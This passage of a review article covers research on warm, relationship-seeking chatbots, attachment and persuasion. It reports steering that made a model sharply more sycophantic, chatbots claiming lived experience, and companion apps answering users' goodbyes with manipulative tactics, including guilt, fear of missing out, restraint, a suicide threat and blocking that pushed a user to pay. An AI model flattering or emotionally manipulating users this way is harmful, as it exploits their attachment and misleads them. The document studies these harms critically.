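Each chatbot's level of relationship-seeking has to stay the same for the whole trial, and instructions are poor at keeping it fixed. The researchers simulated conversations in which users asked the model to change its manner partway through, for example to talk "like we're close friends". Scores for relationship-seeking, on a scale from 1 to 10, shifted by around 4 points when instructions set the model's manner, but by less than 0.25 points when the vector did. Over a month, some people with a cold chatbot would surely have asked it to be friendlier, and with instructions alone the groups' chatbots would have become more alike.

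The vector also gave a wider range than written instructions. One unit of λ moved Llama's score by 2.4 points, while equivalent steps in written instructions moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.8 points and GPT-4o by 0.8. This comparison changes both the method and the model, but *Psychological steering of large language models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) also found that steering beat prompting in 11 of 14 models and gave roughly linear control. In a preliminary study by Kirk and colleagues, 297 people rated the model steadily warmer as λ rose, with hardly any loss of coherence.

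But the vector also made the model more sycophantic. When the researchers raised λ from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trial, its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%. People with a warm chatbot therefore probably had a more agreeable one too, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

### Twenty conversations

The main trial began with 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people at each. They also randomly assigned half the participants to talk about personal matters such as health, careers and relationships, and the other half to discuss British policy with a model that argued in favour of a proposal. For a randomly chosen half of each group, the model received summaries of its earlier conversations with the participant.

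Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes, and on Fridays participants also answered questions about their bond with the chatbot. They earned £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing weeks, and 91% of those who started talking to the chatbot reached the final session.

In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one session and then answered questions again about a month later, without talking to the model in between. The researchers drew both groups from the same pool but did not assign people to the two trials at random, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

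The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones in the main trial.

| Rating from 0 to 100 | Warm versions' lead (pp) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Relying on the model | 2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
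| More like a friend than a tool | 14.5 |

The difference in helpfulness could easily be due to chance. People liked the warm chatbots more without finding them more useful, which is close to the effect one would want when varying charisma in an experiment.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study motivation distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep returning to a slot machine that has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar split. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable participants rated the model, and wanting mainly by how sad participants felt at the end of each week's conversations.

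In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the lead was 4 points. Only about half of the drop came from people tiring of the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. The rest came from people coming to enjoy the cold versions more, by 0.19 points per session. A company that judged by first impressions would have greatly overestimated the long-run appeal of warmth.

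Sadness grew by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions. It grew slightly faster with warmer versions, by an extra 0.6 points a week for each unit of λ, though this result was only just statistically significant. Yet the feeling of being connected and understood, which one would expect to rise in a deepening friendship, fell by 1.7 points a week, and it fell faster with warmer versions.

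What people talked about affected their reliance on the model more than its warmth did. The researchers measured reliance by asking people whether they wished they could talk to the model about problems between sessions, and whether they had used its information or advice. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

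Memory made little difference to liking or attachment, although participants noticed it. When asked whether the model seemed to remember earlier conversations, they gave an average rating of 84 out of 100 when it had a memory and 33 when it didn't. Even when the model had no memory, participants rated the warm versions 13 points more personalised than the cold ones. In the British persuasion experiments, short personal profiles had also added little to a model's persuasiveness. A month of shared history is a stronger test of personalisation than a short profile, but these conversations totalled no more than about three hours.

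### The most appealing dose, and where current models are

Warmth had its largest effects at λ = 0.5, which produced the strongest attachment, the highest engagement ratings and the greatest interest in future AI companionship. At λ = 1, people liked the model less and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the uncanny valley, the theory that robots can become unsettling when they look almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood may put people off for a similar reason. The trial tested only five strengths, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

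To see how warm ordinary models are, the researchers gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each reply for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year, with a margin of error of about 0.25. The researchers scored the steered Llama's replies in the same way, which let them place the other models on the λ scale. The median model from 2025 was at 0.28 (0.22 to 0.39 allowing for error), which is warmer than the unsteered Llama and about halfway to the dose that people in the trial found most appealing.

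If one unit of λ corresponds to about 2.4 points, models were moving up the scale by roughly 0.4 a year, fast enough to pass 0.5 during 2026. This extrapolation is rough, and companies can change course. The scores also come from single replies, while a product's instructions may make the same model much warmer or colder.

The warmth of ordinary assistants matters because people already use them for company. Before the trial, a third of participants said they had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most of them had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a dedicated companion. Kirk and colleagues suggest that current models may be warm partly because developers train them on users' immediate approval.

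### Saying goodbye

People may agree that they feel sad because a questionnaire asks them, so the researchers also tested their behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing at once. Saying goodbye took extra time but earned no extra pay.

44% chose to say goodbye, and they had reported more sadness than the rest (66 out of 100, compared with 36). Some of this may be ordinary politeness, since people say "please" and "thank you" to chatbots too. But the odds of saying goodbye were half as high in the single-session trial, which implies a rate of roughly 28%. Politeness would not obviously grow over a month, though people who complete 20 sessions may differ from those who signed up for one.

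The goodbyes are weaker evidence about warmth. They were most common with the moderately warm version but also fairly common with the coldest, and the average difference between warm and cold versions was not statistically significant. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

### Wellbeing and beliefs about consciousness

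Conversations with warm versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than conversations with cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. The researchers also combined standard questionnaires into two broader health scores, and warmth had no detectable effect on either. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health, which covered depression, anxiety and wellbeing, and 0.04 SD for social health, which covered loneliness and social ties.

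People who spent the month discussing personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics. The personal conversations may not have done any harm, because compared with people who had only one session, the political group seemed to improve while the personal group stayed about the same. That comparison wasn't randomised. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations with AI may take up time that people could have spent on something better for them.

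Warm versions also changed what people believed about AI in general. Participants who had talked to them rated AI assistants 11.0 points higher for seeming conscious. They also scored 4.9 points higher on questions about whether AI really is conscious, is aware of its own existence, and can feel emotions, pleasure or pain, though most still doubted it. Among people who had only one session, the second difference was only 0.9 points, which could be chance, so shifting this belief seems to take repeated contact.

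### How far this resembles addiction

The published summary of Gausen's talk describes the results as "addiction-like patterns" because people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. There are several reasons to be careful with that description.

Sadness rose in every group, including people whose chatbot was cold and formal, and most of the increase came in the final week. By then participants knew they were about to lose daily access to the model, a routine and a small income, and 93% said they had enjoyed taking part. They may have been sad to finish a pleasant, paid task, so the increase isn't necessarily a sign of craving.

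The trial also couldn't show whether people would seek out the chatbot on their own. The researchers set the schedule and paid participants to return, so good attendance is weak evidence that people wanted to use it. A study that measured wanting would let participants use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked, without pay, and record how often they came back.

All participants had the same pay and timetable, so these objections do not explain why sadness was 6.0 points higher, and interest in future companionship 5.8 points higher, with the warm version than with the cold one. Warmth evidently made people somewhat more attached, but it remains unclear whether a difference of that size should be called "addiction".

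The researchers also grouped people by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. Both rose for 45% of them. Another 23% had less liking but more wanting, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. When they compared warm versions in personal conversations with cold ones in political conversations, the estimate was one more for every 11 people.

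These figures are less clinical than they sound, because the study sorted people only by the direction of change. Even a tiny fall in liking and a tiny rise in sadness put someone in the dependency group. Sadness rose for most people anyway, and ratings of the cold versions tended to improve. The warm versions may therefore have produced more "dependency" partly because people tired of them, and not because people wanted them much more.

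Attachment also involves more than sadness at parting. The trial's main measure leaves out seeking closeness and comfort, although the questions about reliance come close to measuring comfort. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review concluded that the studies demonstrated neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction.

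Kirk and colleagues themselves point out two differences from addiction. Larger doses of a drug usually produce more dependence, but the warmest chatbot put people off. People with severe addictions also carry on despite serious harm, while a month of conversations did no clear damage to the average participant. A few vulnerable people could still have been harmed, which a trial of the general population isn't designed to detect.

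### Persuasion results still to come

The trial measured persuasion, but the paper reports none of the results, which Kirk and colleagues say they will publish separately. In the political conversations, participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the model argued for it. Participants also completed weekly tasks designed to test the model's influence, in which they discussed whether to continue with the study, whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and a moral dilemma.

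These data are direct evidence on whether attachment strengthens persuasion. If warmth makes a model more persuasive, people who used warm versions should have changed their views more than other users did. If attachment is the reason, that difference should have grown between the first week and the fourth. Sycophancy could complicate the result, because a model that readily agrees with its user may stop defending its position.

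The published results offer only hints. People with warm versions relied on them slightly more, but that measure is self-reported and combines acting on the model's advice with wanting to talk to it. The shift in beliefs about consciousness is firmer evidence of influence. It would count under Burtell and Woodside's broad definition, and it looks like a much milder form of what happened to Blake Lemoine. It may also involve a kind of deception, since a chatbot that claims lived experience gives its user false information about itself. But this is a belief about AI, formed by spending time with one, and someone who comes to think that a chatbot has feelings may still ignore its views on immigration or pensions.

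## Does warmth make a chatbot more persuasive?

In Kirk and colleagues' research, participants liked warm chatbots more than cold ones, but people can enjoy a chatbot's company without taking its advice. Other researchers have varied a chatbot's manner and measured persuasion directly, though usually within a single conversation.

### Greetings, praise and emojis

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK about a flood barrier for the fictional city of Harborview. A group of experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100, both before and after questioning an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

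The researchers wrote the assistant's arguments in advance and gave everyone the same ones, so only the presentation varied. The warm versions praised the participant's questions ("Great question") and added emojis. The tailored versions explained each point with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. For a nurse, the assistant might have explained the barrier's sensors in terms of a patient's pulse. About 100 people used each of the four versions.

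| Version of the assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Initial approvers who then rejected the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56% |

The assistant with neither warmth nor tailoring reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. After adjusting for personality and experience with AI, Yazan and colleagues estimate that warmth alone made the assistant 7.7 points less persuasive, and tailoring alone 7.6 points less. The version with both was about as persuasive as the version with neither.

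Averaged over the tailored and untailored versions, warmth lowered persuasion by 1.9 points, with a margin of error from a 6.5-point loss to a 2.8-point gain. This is compatible with no effect, so it doesn't show that warmth generally backfires, but it does make a large average benefit unlikely. Neither cue detectably changed how many people switched their decision on the budget.

Warmth might be expected to persuade by winning trust. For that to happen, warmth has to raise trust, and trust has to make people easier to move. A path analysis estimates the two links separately and multiplies them. Yazan and colleagues measured emotional trust (feeling secure and comfortable relying on the assistant) and competent trust (thinking it honest and unbiased), both on seven-point scales:

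- Warmth raised emotional trust by 0.03 points, and each point of emotional trust went with 2.9 points less persuasion. This route contributes 0.03 × −2.9, or about −0.1 points.
- Warmth lowered competent trust by 0.07 points, and each point of competent trust went with 3.5 points more persuasion. This route contributes −0.07 × 3.5, or about −0.2 points.

Together the two routes add up to a negligible −0.3 points on a 100-point scale. The links between trust and persuasion are only correlations, since participants rated their trust after the assistant had made its case. More importantly, warmth did not raise trust in the first place.

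This may be because the difference in warmth was small. Participants rated the neutral versions 4.5 out of 7 for warmth and the warm ones 5.4, so even the neutral assistant seemed fairly friendly. The typical participant also finished the whole study in 12 minutes. Yazan and colleagues suspect that the praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade and the emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. The experiment provides good evidence about surface friendliness, but little evidence about a chatbot that someone has come to care for.

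### Listening, rapport and voice

A chatbot can show warmth in better ways than with emojis. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots argue against the most polarised political views of 1,035 American adults, on subjects such as gun regulation. One version was blunt, while another acknowledged the participant's view, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A control group had a pleasant chat about a non-political topic.

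People whose chatbot argued with them ended up with less extreme views than the control group. Hruschka and Appel attribute this to the counterarguments. They credit the chatbot's receptive manner with making participants feel warmer towards people who disagreed with them, more ready to admit the limits of their knowledge, and more willing to have another such conversation, with a human or an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which skilled, non-judgmental listening likewise did not make video conversations more persuasive. Still, a manner that makes people more willing to talk again gives a chatbot more chances to persuade them.

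Rapport did seem to help in one unusual set-up. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people heard a case about their eating habits alongside a second AI agent that was also being persuaded. When this companion gave in, people's attitudes shifted more if there had been an icebreaker conversation first. When the companion held out after an icebreaker, people's attitudes shifted less than those of people with no companion. An icebreaker may therefore make people more inclined to follow a companion's example. But even with both an icebreaker and a companion that gave in, attitudes did not shift significantly more than with no companion at all.

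A chatbot can also influence people without being especially likeable. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared a chatbot designed to shift people's moral judgments with a control chatbot. The first did shift their judgments, but the 53 participants who rated both chatbots liked it no more than the control and found it no more convincing. With so few raters, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in liking.

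In other studies, pleasantness and persuasiveness have risen or fallen together, but no one has been able to tell whether one caused the other. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down, it became less enjoyable and less persuasive, but it also gave people less information. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a study in which people found GPT-4 more pleasant to talk to than human persuaders. GPT-4 agreed with them more often and offered more pleasantries, but it also wrote four times as many sentences as the humans did.

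There is even less evidence on voice. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people held spoken conversations with a language model and changed their views more than people in control conversations did. So a model can persuade aloud, but this comparison doesn't show that it persuades better aloud than in writing. The participants also saw a transcript as they talked, so speech alone may not explain the effect.

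Across these experiments, a friendlier manner changed people's feelings more reliably than their conclusions. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis of text chatbots with a similar result. Humanlike cues had a small but reliable effect overall, and they affected rapport and trust more than behaviour.

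### What people do differently when they think they are talking to an AI

If closeness makes a source persuasive, anything that reduces closeness should also reduce persuasion. Researchers can test this by telling people that they are talking to an AI.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 492 students in Germany. Each student exchanged answers with a partner for about 15 minutes, either in small talk or on personal subjects such as their most treasured memory. The partner's answers had been written in advance, some by real students and some by PaLM 2, an older Google model, playing fictional students. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from barely touching to almost merged.

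In the personal conversations, participants who believed their partner was human felt closer to the AI's characters (4.5 out of 9) than to the real students (3.9). The characters had disclosed more about themselves, which is easy for a model that invents the life it describes. The difference in closeness was not significant in small talk.

Other participants had the same personal conversations but were told that their partner was an AI. This label lowered closeness whether a person or an AI had written the answers, from 4.2 to 3.7 on average. These participants also wrote shorter replies, but they still felt closer at the end than at the start. The paper's full title includes the claim that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is slightly too strong. The AI's lead was statistically significant only under the human label, but a direct test of whether the label changed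 the lead was inconclusive (p = 0.155, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six). The personal conversations also used answers from only six real students and six invented ones.

Kleinert and colleagues did not measure persuasion. They had planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, but nearly half the participants handed over the maximum, so the game could hardly detect differences between groups.

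People appear to be easier to persuade when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and S. Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

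Tomaino traces this to a belief that there is no point in arguing with a machine. Many people said that AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance. A driver who disagrees with a satnav doesn't usually try to talk it round. Without the effort of defending their own side, people may give the other side more room. (Some of the silence could also be a result of persuasion, since people who are coming round have less to object to.)

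People may also suspect an AI of fewer ulterior motives. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) describes four experiments in which 2,116 people saw a message that contradicted their views, with only its supposed author varied. When the message was about universal healthcare, participants thought ChatGPT was less biased than a human expert and less intent on persuading them. In other experiments, they were more receptive to a message from an AI than to the same message from an influencer or an advocacy group. Lu and colleagues call their evidence on attitude change preliminary. If AI benefits from seeming to have no agenda, revealing the agenda should help people resist it. The full title of *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) includes this finding, "Disclosing Persuasive Intent Reduces Persuasion".

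The advantage of being an AI does not appear in every study. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports on a study in which conversations reduced questionable beliefs whether people thought their partner was a machine or a person. The difference may arise because people have more to say in defence of a conspiracy theory than of morning exercise, or because the facts mattered more in this study than the source. No experiment here suggests that the label "AI" makes a chatbot less influential, even though it makes people feel less close to it, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

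These studies hold the words constant and change only the source, so better arguments can't explain any difference they find. Tomaino's result therefore fits the definition of persuasive charisma as influence through deference, although participants didn't need to like the AI. The result also suggests that warmth could backfire, because a user who comes to see a chatbot as a companion with a mind of its own may decide it is worth arguing with. Nobody seems to have tested this.

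### Who reports being persuaded

Fondness and trust might matter more over several conversations. In the Talk2AI project, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations with one of four models, always about the same subject, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. Before each conversation, they filled in questionnaires on their personality and their trust in language models. Afterward, they rated how much the conversation had changed their views.

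Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of how much change people reported. People who reported more change also tended to be more agreeable and extraverted, and to enjoy thinking hard about things. People who enjoy thinking may take more interest in a counterargument. Yet participants' conviction in their original position stayed largely stable, and those who began very sure rarely became much less so.

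Carrillo and colleagues describe the trusting participants as psychologically susceptible, which suggests that trust caused the change. Their data can't establish that, for several reasons:

- Nobody assigned trust at random. People who trust chatbots may differ in other ways that make them persuadable, or may trust chatbots because a chatbot has convinced them before.
- The outcome was people's own estimate of how far they had moved. Someone who thinks highly of AI may credit it with more influence than it had, and an agreeable person may give a generous rating out of politeness.
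- There was no control group, so some of the reported change could have come from spending four weeks thinking about the subject.
- Few people finished. Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, report that 2,644 people registered and 814 completed all four conversations. Those who disliked talking to the models may have been more likely to leave.

The models had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's opening argument and to keep the conversation on the subject, so they were not set up to be charming either.

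Costello and colleagues also found that trusting people were easier to persuade, but they did not assign trust at random either. Jones and colleagues did randomly give people accurate or inaccurate advisers, but people can follow an adviser with a good record without feeling any affection.

### Months instead of minutes

Researchers have followed relationships with chatbots for weeks at a time, but they have mostly measured the relationship. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a paper on memory in AI companions, describes an early month-long study by Bickmore and Picard in which deliberate relationship-building affected how much people liked and trusted the system and how willing they were to continue. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to three weeks with Replika or to an activity without AI, and looked at their social health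 and their relationships with other people. Neither study shows whether users became easier to persuade.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) found that, over a month, people who already had AI companions came to respond to a generic study chatbot much as they did to their own. If attachment carries over like this, some participants in experiments with unfamiliar chatbots may already be disposed to bond with them, which would complicate tests of whether warmth makes a chatbot more persuasive. Researchers would need to ask about existing companions before assigning anyone to a group.

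Familiarity alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a chatbot persuasive. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), people used a chatbot for four weeks before it began eight weeks of covert persuasion, which moved their views by only 0.034 standard deviations. But the experiment wasn't designed to make people fond of the chatbot.

A direct test would randomly give people a warm or a cold chatbot for several months, then have each chatbot present the same argument. Some people in each group would instead receive the argument from an unfamiliar chatbot. If attachment adds persuasive power, the difference in persuasion between the warm and cold groups should be larger when the argument comes from the chatbot people know. Kirk and colleagues' unpublished persuasion results may partly answer this for month-old bonds. For now, the best reason to expect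 an effect is evidence from human communication, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, that messages can be unusually effective when the recipient already has a relationship with the sender.

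## Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Companion apps can use any influence they gain from a user's affection to keep the user talking. Most earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so longer conversations tend to be worth more. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave.

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. Longer conversations were more likely to include one, so users who say goodbye tend to be more engaged.

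### Six ways to answer a goodbye

The researchers tested six popular apps, 200 times each. A language model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". (The paper's abstract mentions "1,200 real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real.) The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. Suppose a user tells her companion, Milo, that she is going to bed. Milo might use:

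- Premature exit: "Already? You only just got here."
- Fear of missing out: "Sleep well! Oh, I wrote a poem about you today. Want to see it?"
- Emotional neglect: "It's so lonely here when you go. You're all I have."
- Pressure to respond: "Wait, why now? Are you cross with me?"
- Ignoring the goodbye: "So, which film should we talk about next?"
- Restraint: Milo blocks the bedroom door and tells her that she isn't going anywhere.

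Among the five commercial apps, 37% of replies used at least one tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.AI and 14% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing and run as a public benefit corporation, used none of the tactics. Premature exit was the most common tactic and accounted for about a third of the manipulative replies.

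These results don't show that the companies planned the replies. Character.AI hosts millions of user-created characters, and one may grab someone's wrist because a user wrote him as possessive. A model could also have learned to be clingy from romantic fiction, or from training that rewards long conversations. De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open. But Flourish shows that a companion app can accept a goodbye, and other companies could run the same test to find replies that resist goodbyes in their own products.

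### What kept people talking

To measure the effect of these replies, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five tactics. The experiment left out the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then click a button to finish, or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The last column of the table shows their ratings.

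| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

The paper's claim that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times refers to the rise from 0.2 messages to 3.6. The multiple is large mainly because hardly anyone writes back after a polite farewell. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds. In that reply, Jessie said she wanted to say one more thing, and most people would ask what it was. A harmless question might also have kept them for a while, but the experiment didn't include one for comparison.

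Participants also rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped explain why the fear-of-missing-out reply worked. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for all five tactics, but not the extra time, perhaps because people wrote a sharp answer and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any effect. As with the path analysis of warmth and trust, these explanations rest partly on correlations.

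Politeness also seems to have mattered, though it wasn't among the feelings that participants rated. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back. People repeated that they were leaving in 75% of them and were polite about it in 43%. After Jessie grabbed one participant by the arm, the participant offered to come back after 8 p.m. Much of the extra engagement therefore came from people trying to leave without being rude.

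Restraint and emotional neglect made people more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved to be sued. The fear-of-missing-out reply did not detectably increase any of these reactions, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. It was the most effective tactic and also one of the safest for the company, which therefore has little commercial reason to stop using it. In a talk with the same title as the paper, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) added that people were less drawn in by curiosity when they thought a reply was meant to manipulate them. Recognising the tactic may therefore offer some protection.

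These replies worked without a close bond between the user and the app. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, and neither is long enough to form such a bond.

### Attachment, and the urge to look after someone

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that regular users can become attached to a companion in the same sense in which psychologists say that children are attached to their parents. Attachment has four established markers, and De Freitas finds evidence for each:

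- Proximity maintenance is the desire to stay close. In one study, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. ChatGPT users felt less close to it than to any of the people they were asked about.
- Separation distress is grief or longing when the other is gone. When Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users' Reddit posts became sadder. Users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet.
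- A safe haven is someone to turn to for comfort. Many users say their companion helps when they are lonely or upset.
- A secure base is someone whose support gives a person the confidence to go out and do things. De Freitas considers this the weakest case. In one six-week study, students who used a wellbeing companion came to feel more connected to their university, but few studies compare such benefits with those of other kinds of support.

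The review of 12 studies that Dolan described concluded the opposite, that research had not yet demonstrated true attachment. The evidence for the four markers comes from different studies of different people, so it doesn't show that any one user has all of them.

De Freitas's more original idea concerns the caregiving system, which leads people to give comfort when someone else seems distressed. It is separate from attachment, which leads them to seek comfort when they are distressed themselves. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) compares companions to Tamagotchis, the toy pets of the 1990s that needed constant feeding. A companion can appeal to both systems at once. If Milo has comforted a user through a bad month and now says he will be lonely without her, leaving means giving up her source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need her.

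De Freitas calls this "caregiving-system capture". The experiments so far offer little support for it. Of the five tactics, Jessie's neediest reply ("I exist solely for you, remember?") kept people for the shortest time, and guilt explained none of the effect. But participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and the theory predicts that such appeals will work better on people who are already attached. A trial like Kirk and colleagues' month-long study of warm and cold chatbots could test this by randomly varying the chatbot's final message.

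De Freitas also predicts that feeling responsible for a companion will help explain why some users withdraw from other people, even after researchers account for how much comfort the companion gives them. Nobody has yet tested either prediction.

### What long-term users describe

Interviews can cover relationships that have lasted much longer than any experiment. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were, or had been, in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat histories.

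Several of their stories fit caregiving capture. When one man said he was tired of studying, his companion wondered aloud whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, however often she swore that she did. Another woman's companion threatened to kill himself when she tried to break up with him, which left her afraid to try another AI relationship. A third woman's companion blocked her during arguments, and she used up her free daily messages trying to win him back, so she had to pay for more.

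One story also suggests that a companion can influence more than whether someone stays. The woman whose companion blocked her had once told him that she gave up easily when things got hard, and he answered that backing away was a smart way to protect herself. She came to trust him more and to ask for his judgment more often. Experiments have yet to measure this shift from fondness to deference, and her trust may have come from flattery as much as from attachment.

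The chat histories are good evidence that companions send such messages, and the interviews revealed the argument that leads to a paywall, a tactic that a laboratory experiment could easily have missed. But interviews with 16 people can't show how common any of this is. Chen and Hiniker recruited them through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, some had already posted publicly about their relationships, and participants chose which chats to share. The interviews also can't establish what the companies intended. The companion that threatened suicide, for example, was a user-made character based on someone in a book who had a mental illness. The behaviour may not be limited to companion apps, since several participants were in relationships with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

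Research on teenagers has similar limits. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to be by 13- to 17-year-olds. These users described turning to companions for comfort, to explore their identity and to rehearse relationships, but also described dependence and trouble at school and with friends. Knowing that a companion was artificial did not stop them from feeling guilt, obligation or grief, so reminders that it is a machine, which some companion chatbot laws require, may do little to relieve those feelings.

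The researchers had searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so the posts can't show how many teenagers have these problems. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers that gives a better idea of how many use AI companions. It found that 72% had tried one and 13% used one daily. A third had chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person.

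### Relief from loneliness, and users without visible harm

Companions seem to make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. In experiments by De Freitas and others, talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. Users felt this relief repeatedly over a week of daily use, but it did not build up. In another study, texting a randomly chosen human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. In one survey of Replika users, 3% said the app had helped keep them from killing themselves.

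Ordinary conversations also suggest that many users come to no obvious harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 conversations, none of them purely roleplay, that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. In 63% of the conversations, users showed at least one behaviour associated with relying on the AI too much, such as treating it as a genuine companion or deferring to it on emotional matters. Only 12 conversations (10.5%) contained visible signs of harm.

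Even some of those 12 may overstate the problem, because the researchers counted negative emotions as harm. One man was upset because his Replika asked his name just after he told it that his wife was cheating on him. But a chat history might not reveal a neglected friendship or a night without sleep, and people with the most troubling conversations may have been less willing to donate them.

The same relationship can also both help and burden a user. One user told a companion that it had helped keep them alive and that they felt guilty for not making enough time for it. De Freitas's theory would predict that guilt, even though guilt played no measurable part in the short experiments.

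### Character.AI changes hands

Users bond with a character, but a company controls what the character says, and the company can change. Character.AI lets people create characters and talk to them, and it has 28 million active users, according to De Freitas. Earlier in 2026, it settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

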